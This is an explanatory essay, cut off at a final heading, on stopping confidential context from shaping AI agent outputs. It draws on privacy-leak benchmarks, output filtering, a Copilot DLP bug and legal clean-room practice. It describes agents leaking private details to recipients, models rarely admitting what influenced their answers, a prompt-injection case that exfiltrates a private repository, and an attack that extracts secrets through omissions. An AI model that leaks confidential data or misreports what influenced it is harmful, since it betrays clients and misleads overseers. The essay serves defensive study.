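# Keeping confidential context out of AI agent outputs: clean rooms, information-flow control and proof of non-derivation

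## What it means for an output to derive from a secret

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading data, calling software tools and acting on the results. Law firms, consultancies and software companies give agents confidential material because the work requires it, and the same agent may later write for a reader who has no right to that material. Even if the agent repeats none of the confidential words, the material can still change what it writes, and searching the output for those words won't detect this. The organisation that runs the agent (the deployer) therefore has to keep the material from influencing the output, and may one day have to show a client or a court that it did.

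A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word. To write each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness. It computes these probabilities from its context. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model, including instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and the message history.

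An agent's context grows as it works. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) describes the cycle for a request such as "reply to the first email". The agent's software assembles a prompt from the request, the system's policies, any earlier state and a list of available tools. The model proposes tool calls, and the software executes them, perhaps opening the email and checking a calendar. The model then reads the results and either answers or proposes more calls. After a few rounds, one context can contain text from several owners.

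Here, a secret is any input that a given recipient is not entitled to receive or benefit from, whether or not it is legally a trade secret. Whether an input is secret therefore depends on the recipient. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with the unanswered email in an inbox. The inbox contains an email from Priya with the quarterly sales figures and another from Marco, who may not see the figures early. The figures are secret from Marco but not from Alex or Priya, so an agent that reads both emails before replying to Marco has a secret in its context.

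### How secrets reach the context

Documents are the most obvious route, and the deployer often cannot list in advance which ones an agent will open. Anthropic describes agents that hold only file paths, stored queries and web links, and load the contents when a task seems to need them. In *Agents and Ethical Walls*, written for the legal-AI vendor Harvey, Pereyra (2026) imagines a lawyer who asks an agent to review one side's promises in a share purchase agreement. The agent might pull fifty documents from the firm's files, one of which may be in the wrong folder or concern a different client with a similar name. A search about an industry can likewise return a passage from a restricted file.

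Email and messaging also give agents a continuing supply of confidential information. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns lawyers that agents may have persistent access to mail, document systems, calendars and client files, and that a badly configured agent may disclose confidential information across different matters.

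Many assistants extract facts and preferences from past conversations, store them as memories, and insert them into later conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) tests these memories in cases where the later conversation has nothing to do with the earlier one. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) uses the term "cross-domain leakage" for cases where memories from one social setting inappropriately influence outputs in another.

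A message from another agent can contain a secret without showing where it came from. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, a lead agent delegates to sub-agents, each of which may process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. If a sub-agent read a restricted file, its summary may reflect the file's contents without naming the file. A user's instruction can also reveal a secret. If a partner who knows one client's plans tells the agent to "look hard at pricing" for a competitor, the partner has passed on part of those plans, even if the agent never opens a restricted document.

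### The forms a leak can take

Suppose an advisory firm's agent has read client A's unannounced plan to raise prices by 8 percent in March. The firm then asks the agent to advise client B, A's competitor.

The crudest leak is verbatim text, where the memo to B contains a sentence or a figure from the plan. Consumer agents leak this way too. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that a Toronto man let Meta's agent Muse sell his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without telling the man, Muse gave the buyer his home address, and the buyer turned up late at night. Anyone who read the messages could see the leak.

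A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the content, as in "a major rival expects to charge more from spring". The memo can also let B infer the plan without stating it, for example through a forecast that B will gain customers in March if it doesn't change its own prices. Shim and colleagues also count three other things as disclosure: confirming or denying a guess, selective edits, and annotations that reveal a fact nobody wrote down.

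The secret can influence a choice or recommendation that contains no statement about A. For example, the agent might advise B to raise its prices because of the secret, but support the advice entirely from public filings. Every sentence in the memo may be true and properly sourced.

Omission is harder still to notice. The agent might leave a discount campaign off B's list of options because A's plan makes one look unnecessary. Shim and colleagues based an attack on omission. They asked an agent to clean up a page that mixed real and invented records about a person, and the entries it refused to delete showed which were real. Avoidance can also reveal a secret in ordinary text. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that models told to protect a number tend to avoid writing it when a user asks for random numbers, which helps an observer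 work out the number.

### Influence and resemblance

An output derives from a secret if the secret had a causal influence on it, meaning that a different secret would have changed the output or how likely it was. The definition includes likelihood because a model that samples randomly can give two different answers to the same question, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the secret influenced it.

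Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, gives a precise version of this idea. He treats a language model as a family of probability distributions over outputs, one for each prompt. To find out what the model might have written given another prompt, one runs it again on that prompt. If *s* is the secret, *c* the rest of the context and *y* an output, then *y* derives from *s* when P(*y* | *c*, *s*) differs from P(*y* | *c*, *s′*) for some alternative *s′*, such as a different price plan or a blank page. Beckers argues against a more elaborate method, from Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, which favours counterfactual outputs close to the original one and requires access to the model's sampling procedure. His method requires only the ability to run the model, which is all most deployers have. *Leave-one-out* tests apply the same idea to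 one piece of the input at a time. *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence for agents that read untrusted text, uses them to measure how much removing a passage changes the model's output distribution.

Resemblance to a secret is a poor guide to whether an output derives from it. An agent that has never seen A's plan might still advise B to raise prices by 8 percent in March, because both companies buy the same raw material and its cost has gone up. That advice would match A's plan without deriving from it. An agent that has read the plan might instead advise B to hold its prices and pick up the customers A is about to lose. This advice is the opposite of A's plan, but the plan may be the only reason the agent gave it.

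*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes agreement from dependence. If a model would have given the user's suggested answer anyway, it agrees with the user but does not depend on the suggestion. The paper calls information influential if the model gives the answer the information supports when it is present, and rarely gives that answer when it is absent. This is narrower than derivation because it covers only answers that match the information. If A's plan pointed towards a price rise, advice to hold prices would not count as influenced by the plan, even if it derived from the plan. The results also give a reason not to rely on the agent's own account. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of eleven leading models acknowledged the influence in only 1 to 31 percent of cases.

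Under a strict definition, an output can derive from a secret that has nothing to do with the task. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model conditions every token on its full context, so a secret anywhere in that context can shift the probabilities. They placed a four-digit PIN in a model's instructions and asked for lists of random numbers. The lists carried a statistical trace of the PIN even after the researchers removed every list containing the PIN or a near copy. But when they asked for whole numbers from 1 to 10, the model produced almost the same list whatever the PIN was, and their method did no better than chance. Some derivation is therefore likely once a secret is in the context, and the useful question is how much. An agent that gives business advice has much more opportunity to reflect what else it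 has read than one that fills in a form with one correct answer.

### Two clients and one price plan

Suppose the advisory firm ran its agent 100 times on client B's question with only public filings in the context, and another 100 times with client A's plan added.

| What the agent has read | Recommends a price rise | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Public filings only | 50 runs | 50 runs |
| Public filings and A's plan | 80 runs | 20 runs |

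The plan has a large effect, adding 30 recommendations to raise prices in every hundred, and A would have good reason to object. But B receives only one memo. Suppose it recommends a rise. The standard measure of how strongly this supports the conclusion that the agent had read A's plan is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the recommendation if the agent had read the plan, divided by its probability if the agent had not. Here it is 0.80 / 0.50, or 1.6.

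A ratio of 1.6 is weak evidence that the agent had seen the plan. A reader who began with even odds should now put the chance at about 62 percent, and one who began at 10 percent should put it at about 15. Had the memo advised against a rise, the ratio would have been 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.4, and the even-odds reader would drop to about 29 percent, which is still too high to rule out that the agent had seen the plan. Either way, a reader can't tell from the recommendation alone. Even full access to the agent would not settle what caused this particular memo, because the test on Beckers's account is to rerun the agent without the plan, and it then recommends a rise half the time.

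The example reduces the memo to a yes or a no. A real memo also has a size and a date for the rise, an order of argument and a choice of evidence, and some of these details may reveal the plan. To test how much a trained observer can learn from such details, Fairoze and colleagues trained a small classifier on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether a given personal memory had been in the model's context. They asked only whether the memory was present, not what it contained, to separate influence from disclosure. The classifier did clearly better than a second language model that searched the text for signs of the memory, and in one case it detected a memory that the output never discussed. Its judgements were still far from certain, and neither B's managers nor A's lawyers have such a classifier.

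Many outputs together can give stronger evidence than one. If the firm's agent advised twenty comparable competitors in separate runs and recommended a rise to sixteen of them, the ratios would multiply to about 47 in favour of the agent having read the plan. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the same arithmetic to recover a PIN by adding up faint traces over some twenty lists. The firm can get some evidence about derivation by rerunning its agent with and without the plan, but B has only a single memo and cannot do this. Pereyra makes the same complaint about the lawyers who supervise agents, since they see the output but not the process.

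### Training, theft and the three practices

Two better-known risks are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that an AI provider trains its models on what customers type. The State Bar of California warns that a tool may learn from a lawyer's input and later use it in a response to a different user, and The Week's *What not to share when using AI for personal finance help* reports a Stanford finding that six large AI companies train on chat data by default. Training puts the secret into the model itself. A contract that forbids training guards against this, but it doesn't protect client A, whose plan was in the agent's context while the agent wrote for B.

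The other risk is theft. Microsoft describes an attack in which an outsider posts a request in a public code repository, and a coding assistant with access to a private repository obeys it and publishes the private data. Security engineers call this prompt injection, meaning that text the agent reads contains hostile instructions. The advisory firm's case involves no attacker. The firm was entitled to show A's plan to its agent, and B never asked about A. Some of the same controls help in both cases, but a firm that keeps out every intruder may still give B the benefit of A's plan.

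Three existing practices are relevant to the problem. Clean-room software development separates the people who have seen a secret from the people who build the product, and keeps records of the separation. In trade secret cases, courts have long decided, usually without a confession, whether someone used a secret or reached the same result independently. Information-flow control, a computer security technique, attaches labels to data, carries them to everything computed from that data, and blocks an output when the labels exclude its recipient.

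## What instructions and output filters can and cannot prevent

Deployers often start with simpler defences than these. They tell the model not to reveal the secret, choose a model trained to respect privacy, scan outputs for forbidden text, or have a second model check them. Such defences can stop an agent from stating a secret, but they are much weaker when the secret only influences what the agent recommends, because they depend on the model's own judgement or on the finished text.

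### Telling the model to keep a secret

The easiest defence to set up is a line in the agent's instructions, such as "do not reveal client A's plans to anyone else". This line and the secret are in the same context, and both influence what the model writes. No separate program checks the output.

Two studies from mid-2026 measured how often agents disclose too much in everyday tasks, with no attacker involved. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate 1,350 scenarios in which an agent reads mail, files or customer records and then sends a message or posts something, and kept 200 of them for testing. Two judge models, guided by notes from human annotators, decided whether each message disclosed something it shouldn't have (a leak) or left out something the task needed (an omission). Each agent did the tasks with and without an instruction to protect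 privacy.

| Model | Leaks, no instruction | Leaks, with instruction | Omissions, no instruction | Omissions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 14.5% | 18.3% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 22.8% | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 30.3% | 36.1% | 32.6% |

The instruction cut leaks by between a quarter and two fifths. GPT-5.5, which did best and was also one of the two judges, still leaked in about one scenario in seven. In one test, the agent had to ask a foundation for a $12,500 grant, and GPT-5.5 added the applicant's bank balance. In another, a manager told the agent to give only the high-level reason for a worker's absence, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to the HR director that the worker was in a safehouse under police protection.

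*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested fifteen agents on 117 tasks in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each task listed items the output had to include and items it had to leave out. Twelve agents leaked in more than half of the tasks, and the average leak rate was 67.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 percent of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3 percent, although both completed most of the work. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8 percent, partly because it refused 41.9 percent of the tasks.

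Some of these leaks are debatable. In one run, the user said Nora wanted a status update and asked the agent to send her what remained on the to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7 sent all twelve items, including the vet, the plumber and an outside business contact. The benchmark counts this as a serious leak, but the agent did roughly what the user had asked.

Neither benchmark gives a leak rate for ordinary office work. Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which models had already leaked, and Goel and Gurevych used a search program that favoured tasks on which trial agents both finished the work and leaked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak rate was 41 percent on one benchmark and 98 percent on the other, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. The rates are more useful for comparing models and defences.

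Specific instructions reduced leaks when Goel and Gurevych tested three of them on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The first told the agent to read only the fields the task required, and the second gave it a four-point checklist. The third required it, before writing anything, to name the recipient and what would be appropriate to share with them. Among tasks the agents did not refuse, the average leak rate fell from 51.7 percent to between 15.8 and 19.0 percent. The agents also included more of what the tasks required.

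Longer conversations make leaks more likely. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) built 4,410 dialogues between pairs of agents from CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark that gives ten invented people about 147 personal facts each and labels which facts are appropriate to share in each of 49 tasks. When the researchers lengthened the dialogues from one turn to six, leakage rose by up to three times. Agents that shared more of what the task needed also shared more of what they should have withheld. The seven models were all open-weight and fairly small, so the leading models may behave differently. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that an agent also becomes more likely to disclose private details after seeing other agents do so.

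PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark by Shao and colleagues, found a gap between the privacy norms models state when asked and what they do during a task. Shim and colleagues also point to a structural weakness in having the model decide whether a privacy rule applies. Anyone who can write into its context can present the request as something else, such as filling in a shared document. Their defence, FLOWSEAL, therefore runs its checks outside the agent's context.

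An agent can also obey the instruction and still let client A's plan shape its advice to client B. Neither benchmark would count that advice as a leak, because both test for private information in what the agent sends. A stricter instruction, such as "do not let A's plan affect your advice", gives the deployer no way to check whether the model complied, since the model's own account is unreliable.

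### Training a model to respect privacy

Training is meant to make a model withhold private information however the deployer words its instructions. For *PrivacyAlign*, 599 people compared pairs of agent responses. They marked what each response leaked or omitted, said which they preferred and explained why. Tamber and colleagues then trained three small open-weight models by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote several responses to a scenario, and a judge model, which was given the human notes, compared them in pairs. Training then made the responses the judge preferred more likely.

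The best of the three, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, cut its leaks from 56.1 to 28.6 percent of test scenarios. Its share of responses with neither a leak nor an omission rose from 19.1 to 32.6 percent, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 37.3 percent. An older method, which rewards the model according to whether listed strings appear in its output, reduced the same model's leaks to 38.3 percent. But it also raised omissions from 53.4 to 61.5 percent, so the model had partly learned to say less.

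People do not fully agree on the norms either. Two annotators who judged the same response agreed about leaks 78.4 percent of the time. A law firm or consultancy also has rules that general training could not contain, such as a recent decision to wall off one client's team from another's. The agent can learn of that decision only through its context, so the firm is again relying on instructions.

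This kind of training is also unlikely to reduce hidden influence. The annotators read the scenario and the two responses, but not the files and memories the agent had read. They would have had no reason to penalize a recommendation that relied on a confidential file without mentioning it.

### Scanning outputs for known text

Data loss prevention software checks text against stored rules before it leaves an organisation. In *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that filters for agents look for personal details such as names and account numbers, credentials such as passwords and private keys, and categories that the organisation defines. The filter either masks the match or blocks the output. AWS warns against relying on the model to censor itself. It also warns against checking only the replies that users see, because agents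 also write to memory, logs and other agents.

The simplest filter rules describe a format. A payment card rule, for example, looks for a run of digits of the right length that passes an arithmetic check. Such a rule can't detect client A's price plan, which has no special format.

For a document like that, the deployer can register the text itself. Exact matching looks for the same passage in the output. Fuzzy matching typically breaks both texts into short overlapping runs of words and counts how many they share, so it still works if someone changes a few words, but it fails on a real paraphrase. For example, "Client A will raise prices by 8 percent in March" and "a major rival expects to charge more from spring" share no two consecutive words. The deployer can lower the threshold for a match, but the filter will then block more harmless text on the same subject. AWS cautions that users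 start to work around a filter that masks too much.

A planted marker is a random string that the deployer hides in a confidential file and then searches for in outputs. An agent that never received the file has practically no chance of writing the same twenty random characters, so a match is close to proof that the file's text reached the agent. The absence of a match is very little evidence that it didn't, because a model writing a price memo has no reason to copy a random string. If an agent that has read the file copies the marker in one run out of a hundred, the likelihood ratio for an output without the marker is 0.99 / 1, which barely changes the estimated odds that the agent read the file.

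Text filters also miss what an agent reveals through its actions. *SPILLage* (2026) studied web agents on Amazon and eBay and treated clicks, scrolling and the choice of search filters as ways to disclose information about the user. An agent that ticks "gluten-free" on every search tells the shop something about its user's health without writing any text.

A pattern also doesn't account for who will read the text. A home address belongs in a message to a courier but not in a public forum post. *Say Something Else* (2026) concludes that fixed filtering rules alone cannot handle privacy for agents, and that users cannot be expected to list every sensitive detail in advance.

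### Labels on the input

Data loss prevention rules can also apply to a model's input, keeping labelled material away from the model. For example, an organisation can label an email confidential and set a rule forbidding Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant built into Outlook and Teams, from processing it. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports a bug that came to light in January 2026 and let Copilot summarise such emails even though the labels and rules were in place.

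The bug affected users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably include whole threads, and so other people's emails. Microsoft blamed a code error and fixed it. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the company maintained that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

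That defence covers access by the user. It would not stop a confidential draft's contents from reaching an outside supplier if the user asked Copilot to summarise the draft and then write to the supplier in the same conversation.

*Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026), a tutorial for administrators, explains that a file can carry the label "Highly Confidential" while no rule for Copilot refers to that label. Even the right rule can miss citations, file titles and files that users upload with a prompt. Copilot uses only files that the user may view, but *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through old group memberships and sites shared with the whole company. Few people had the patience to look for those files, but an agent can search them all quickly.

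### Asking a second model to judge the output

A second model can check a draft before it goes out, then approve, edit or block it. Its input includes the draft and perhaps also the task, the recipient and a list of secrets. It may recognise a paraphrase that string matching would miss.

How well a second model filters drafts depends on the information it is given. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove private information from drafts without telling it which items were private. The leak rate fell from 37.7 to 10.2 percent, but the share of outputs that contained everything the task required also fell, from 63.3 to 22.5 percent. The filter model wasn't told what each task was for, so it removed necessary details along with private ones. The three instructions described earlier reduced leaks almost as much, to between 12.5 and 15.4 percent of all tasks, and made the outputs more complete.

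Judges also disagree about what counts as a leak. Tamber and colleagues measured agreement among four judge models from Google and OpenAI using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average was 0.47, rising to 0.71 when the judges could read human notes on other responses to the same task.

Goel and Gurevych report much better agreement. Two people who checked a sample of the scores agreed with the automatic scorer at a kappa of 0.89, and a judge from a different model family reached the same verdict on leaks in 99.8 percent of cases. Agreement is probably higher because their scenarios specify which items must stay private, so the judge only has to find those items and doesn't have to decide what is confidential. Models can get that decision badly wrong. Tamber and colleagues found that the model that drew up PrivacyLens's lists of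 sensitive items often included the information the recipient had asked for, such as details a patient emails to a fertility clinic because it needs them for a consultation.

Giving a judge a list of confidential information does not help it detect whether that information influenced an output. A judge that has A's plan can confirm that the memo to B doesn't state it, but neither the judge nor a human reader can tell from one memo whether the plan changed the advice.

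### Launder-Bench: does similarity reveal derivation?

String matching and model judges both compare an output with a secret, so their value as evidence depends on how reliably similarity shows whether the output was derived from the secret. Software is good for testing this because researchers can create programs whose origin they know.

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Launder-Bench*, started from 282 real software repositories, 199 mainly in Python and 83 in Java. A coding agent described what each program did and then built a new program from the description alone, sometimes in a different programming language. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it reproduced enough of the original's results on test inputs. They count every rewrite as derived, even though the agent had no access to the original code while writing it, because the description came from the original.

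The benchmark also needed programs that resemble a source for reasons other than copying. The researchers collected independent repositories from the same field, including programs with the same purpose, and screened them for copying. They don't claim to have proved each one legally or historically independent.

In the first task, a detector has to distinguish 1,128 pairs of a rewrite and its source from pairs of a rewrite and an independent program. The detector gives each pair a similarity score. The researchers summarise its performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen derived pair scores higher than a randomly chosen independent pair. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

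UniXcoder, a neural network that converts code into lists of numbers for comparison, scored 0.66, the highest of the detectors that could process the whole benchmark. All four methods based on words, characters or simple statistics scored below 0.5. The one that measured shared vocabulary scored 0.29, which means the independent pairs usually had more words in common than the derived pairs did.

The second task has 229 queries, each giving the detector a rewrite and twenty candidate repositories, exactly one of which is the true source. UniXcoder ranked the true source first in 22 percent of queries, compared with the 5 percent expected from guessing. Because some candidate always ranks first, Hu and colleagues added a stricter test. They measured each source's similarity to several independent programs and took the highest score as the top of the "independent-code band". A detector gets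 credit only if it ranks the true source first and the rewrite's similarity to that source is above the band.

For example, a rewrite might score 0.75 against its source and no more than 0.70 against the other nineteen candidates, so the source ranks first. But if the source scores 0.80 against an independently written program, a score of 0.75 is no evidence of derivation. Under this test, UniXcoder's success rate dropped from 22 percent to 1 percent, and no detector did better than 2 percent.

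The band also gives a yes-or-no test, which flags a single pair if its score is above the band. The table shows how often three detectors flagged derived and independent pairs, and the resulting likelihood ratios.

| Detector and test set | Derived pairs flagged | Independent pairs flagged | Ratio if flagged | Ratio if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder, all pairs | 2.3% | 0.4% | 5.8 | 0.98 |
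| CodeBERT, Java rewritten in Java | 37% | 13.2% | 2.8 | 0.73 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Java rewritten in Java | 50% | 24.3% | 2.1 | 0.66 |

Neither a low nor a high similarity score proves whether an output was derived. When UniXcoder did not flag a pair, the likelihood ratio was 0.98, which would lower an even chance that the program was derived only to about 49 percent. GraphCodeBERT caught far more derived programs but also flagged almost a quarter of the independent ones, so a flag from it would raise an even chance only to about 67 percent. In a further test on twenty queries, the researchers removed the true source from the candidates. CodeBERT still identified one of the remaining programs as the source five times, and UniXcoder did so twice.

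This is partly because programs that do the same job need some of the same words. In a typical rewrite, about half of the measured word overlap with the source came from terms in the description of what the program had to do. An independent programmer working from the same description would use many of them too. Two advisers writing about the same industry will likewise cite the same costs, competitors and public filings.

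These results are limited because the detectors in the table date from 2020 to 2022, and a better one may find traces that they missed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that low scores "do not establish independent authorship". A business memo also differs from a program because no test suite determines its content, but that freedom makes a secret's influence harder to find by comparison.

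### What filters are good for

Filters work very well for distinctive secrets, such as a password, a private key, a bank account number or the code name of an unannounced project. These have no innocent reason to appear in a memo to client B, so a match is strong evidence of a leak, and blocking the memo does little harm. Filtering for "8 percent" would work poorly, because the figure appears in many harmless documents.

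Filters can also catch much of the careless oversharing that the benchmarks measure, if someone has listed what must not go out. In Goel and Gurevych's tests, a simple text matcher with such a list agreed with the model judge on 97.7 percent of verdicts about leaks, which suggests that most agents repeated the private items nearly word for word. An advisory firm could list client A's name, project names and most distinctive unpublished figures, and hold any document for client B that contains one of them until a person has looked at it. AWS also recommends logging every match and its destination, since a sudden rise in matches can be a sign that someone is trying to extract data through the agent.

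## How a clean room works in software development

A clean room controls what the people doing the work have read, whereas a filter checks the finished work for traces of a secret. One group, the exposed side, may study the protected material. Another group, the clean side, builds the product from approved inputs and never sees that material. If both groups keep good records, the company can later show what material the builders had.

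Two unrelated practices have almost the same name, but neither is meant to keep a programmer away from a competitor's work. Harlan Mills and his colleagues developed *cleanroom software engineering* at IBM in the 1980s to prevent defects. Programmers check their code against a formal specification by reasoning about it, and a separate team then runs and tests it. The name comes from the dust-free rooms where factories make computer chips. A *data clean room* is a shared computing environment that lets, for example, a retailer and an advertiser compare customer records without giving each other the records. Law360's *How Cos. Can Use Data Clean Rooms to Address Privacy* (2025) presents it as a way to comply with privacy law.

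### The PC clones

Clean rooms became famous in the early 1980s, when IBM's competitors wanted to sell computers that could run software written for the IBM PC. That software relied on the PC's BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program on a chip that starts the computer and handles the keyboard, screen and disks. A compatible computer had to handle the software's requests in the same way, but IBM owned the copyright in the BIOS code. Corona Data Systems and Eagle Computer settled copyright disputes with IBM in 1984 and had to rewrite their own BIOS code.

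Compaq and Columbia Data Products avoided this by using clean rooms. So did Phoenix Technologies, which licensed its BIOS to other manufacturers from 1984. Phoenix engineers studied IBM's code, which was about 8 kilobytes, and described everything it did without quoting any of it. A programmer who had never seen IBM's code then wrote the new BIOS from that description. His experience was with a Texas Instruments chip, and he had never worked with the Intel processors used in the PC.

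IBM had printed the complete BIOS listing in a technical manual, so Phoenix looked beyond experienced PC programmers, who might well have read it. Because the listing was published, the BIOS code was not a secret. Phoenix was therefore free to use anything its engineers learned from the listing about how the machine behaved, as long as it did not copy IBM's code.

### From protected material to finished product

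The Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, sets out the modern procedure in its *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), which a working group of trade secret specialists wrote by consensus. The *Commentary* is advisory and warns that a company can follow every recommendation and still have an ineffective clean room. In one example, a company has been using a competitor's technology under a licence that is about to expire, and decides to build its own version instead of renewing.

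The company first has to define what the clean side may not see. The licence probably defines confidential information, but that definition may cover only part of what the competitor handed over, or extend to other documents. The company then writes a protocol, which sets the rules of the clean room and goes to everyone involved. The protocol has to describe the protected material without revealing it. A sample in the commentary refers to "certain chemical combinations" that a competitor developed to improve how jet fuel burns. A company can exclude more than the law requires, but it should record that it did so out of caution. Otherwise, someone might later read the protocol as evidence that ordinary information was protected.

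Next, a manager, who is often a lawyer, decides who can work on the clean side. The manager should normally exclude anyone who might reasonably be thought to have seen the protected material. The Sedona Conference suggests a questionnaire about each candidate's previous work. Experience with industry-standard technology is useful because it helps explain how the person could have built the product independently, but experience with the competitor's technology is a reason to exclude them. The protocol lists the members of each team and the dates they joined or left.

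If the clean side needs to know what an existing product does, an exposed team studies that product and writes a functional specification, which lists what the new product must do and how it must connect to other systems. For example, the new product might have to open a certain type of file and report an error if the file is damaged. The specification should not explain how the existing product does these things.

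A monitor reads the specification before the clean side does. If the monitor finds protected information, they send the specification back to the exposed team, which removes the information and resubmits the specification. This repeats until the monitor finds none and passes the specification to the clean side. The clean side then builds the product from the specification and a list of approved materials.

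The builders will probably have questions, and a helpful answer could easily reveal too much. They send their questions to the monitor, who forwards them to the exposed team and checks the reply before passing it on. A sample protocol in The Sedona Conference's March 2025 draft includes an option that requires all such messages to be in writing and lets the monitor edit them. The draft also allows people to write to the clean side directly and copy in the monitor. This is quicker, but the monitor may not discover a leak until the clean side has read it.

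Both sides keep records throughout. The clean side logs every document, article and product it consults, and notes when and how it obtained any product it took apart. The exposed side logs the protected material it received and everything it sent to the clean side. The record of each message should show the date, content, sender and recipient. If a company's ordinary development tools already record all this, it may not need a separate log, but it may need to keep the records for longer than usual. The two sides also need separate storage, with access limited to named people. If they use physical rooms, the sample protocol requires keycards and forbids following a colleague through the door.

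Everyone involved signs an agreement to follow the protocol. At the end, the company can ask the clean side to confirm in writing that it did not use protected information, and ask exposed employees to confirm that they did not provide any. Someone who leaves partway should sign the same statement before leaving. These statements are weaker evidence than the logs, because people may not remember where an idea came from, but they make it harder for someone to claim later that nobody explained the rules.

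The protocol requires people to report any exposure immediately. The company can then remove the exposed person from the clean side, isolate the documents, or redo the affected part. If the information was important and has spread through the whole project, the company may have to start again with a new team. Good records can also show which parts of the work came before the exposure.

### The monitor and other exceptions to the wall

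The Sedona Conference describes a trade-off in choosing a monitor. An outsider has no stake in the product and will look more independent to a court. Some courts have given the job to a magistrate judge. But an outsider may not know the technology well enough to recognise protected information. An engineer or lawyer from inside the company is more likely to recognise it, and knows the company's documents and procedures, but may favour the company or appear to.

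The commentary says it may be best to hire a monitor who has never had access to the protected information. But such a monitor has to rely on the protocol's description of the material, which is supposed to avoid disclosing it. A monitor who knows only that "certain chemical combinations" are off limits cannot tell whether a particular combination in the specification is one of them. For a complicated secret, it would make sense to give an independent monitor a confidential list of the actual details, and then treat that person as exposed for any later project.

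Another drawback of using a lawyer as monitor is the possible loss of privilege, which normally prevents the other side in a lawsuit from demanding to see conversations between a company and its lawyer. According to the commentary, courts have indicated that privilege does not cover what a lawyer who knows the secret tells the clean side while acting as monitor. The commentary therefore suggests that a different lawyer should advise the clean team on legal questions such as patents.

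Some exposed people are hard to exclude. An executive who studied a competitor during failed merger talks may now have to approve the company's own product. The commentary suggests limiting such a person to high-level guidance, or to approving or rejecting the finished product. The secret can still influence the product even if the executive writes no part of it. For example, an executive who knows that the competitor tried and abandoned a design can reject that design without giving a reason. The clean team would then build something else because of information it had never seen.

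### NEC v. Intel: a clean room as an experiment

A company can also use a clean room after two programs have been written, to find out whether they are similar because one was copied. The Japanese company NEC did this in a dispute with Intel. According to *Intel vs NEC* (Babbage, 2023), NEC introduced two processors in March 1984, the V20 and V30, that could replace Intel's 8088 and 8086 and run the same programs. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the instructions inside a processor that control its transistors. NEC asked a federal court in California to rule that it had not infringed.

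NEC had not used a clean room to write its microcode, and early internal versions had been closer to Intel's than the version it sold. NEC attributed the remaining similarities mainly to hardware constraints, since two processors that carry out the same instructions with similar circuits may need similar microcode. Intel replied with other signs of copying, which the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported during the trial. NEC's microcode contained some of the same errors as Intel's, and NEC had written it unusually quickly and documented little of the work. The shared errors were potentially the most damaging evidence, because hardware constraints don't usually cause two engineers to make the same mistake.

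In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, Judge William Gray (1989) held that a company accused of infringement, in this case NEC, has to show that constraints explain the similarities. NEC's best evidence came from an engineer who had seen neither company's microcode. Tech Monitor reported that he received the relevant hardware and had to write his own microcode for it. NEC said the result was very similar to Intel's, while Intel said there were significant differences.

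Gray ruled for NEC in February 1989 and treated the clean-room version as compelling evidence that constraints had caused the similarities. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* reports that he also held that copyright covers microcode, which Intel had wanted to establish. But Tech Monitor explained that Intel had lost its own copyright because it had allowed chips to be distributed without a copyright notice.

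The engineer's work was a kind of control experiment, like running the advisory firm's agent without client A's plan. If someone who has never seen Intel's microcode writes the same routine, then the routine is not much more likely to appear with copying than without it, so the likelihood ratio for that similarity is close to 1. But NEC's experiment had only one engineer, so it showed that someone could write similar code independently, but not how often that would happen.

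It also didn't show that NEC's own microcode was independent. NEC had developed the final version from earlier ones that were closer to Intel's, so Intel's microcode had probably influenced it. Copyright law allowed this because infringement depended on whether the final version copied too much of Intel's protected expression. An output can therefore be causally derived from someone else's work without infringing its copyright.

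### Computer Associates v. Altai: repairing a contaminated program

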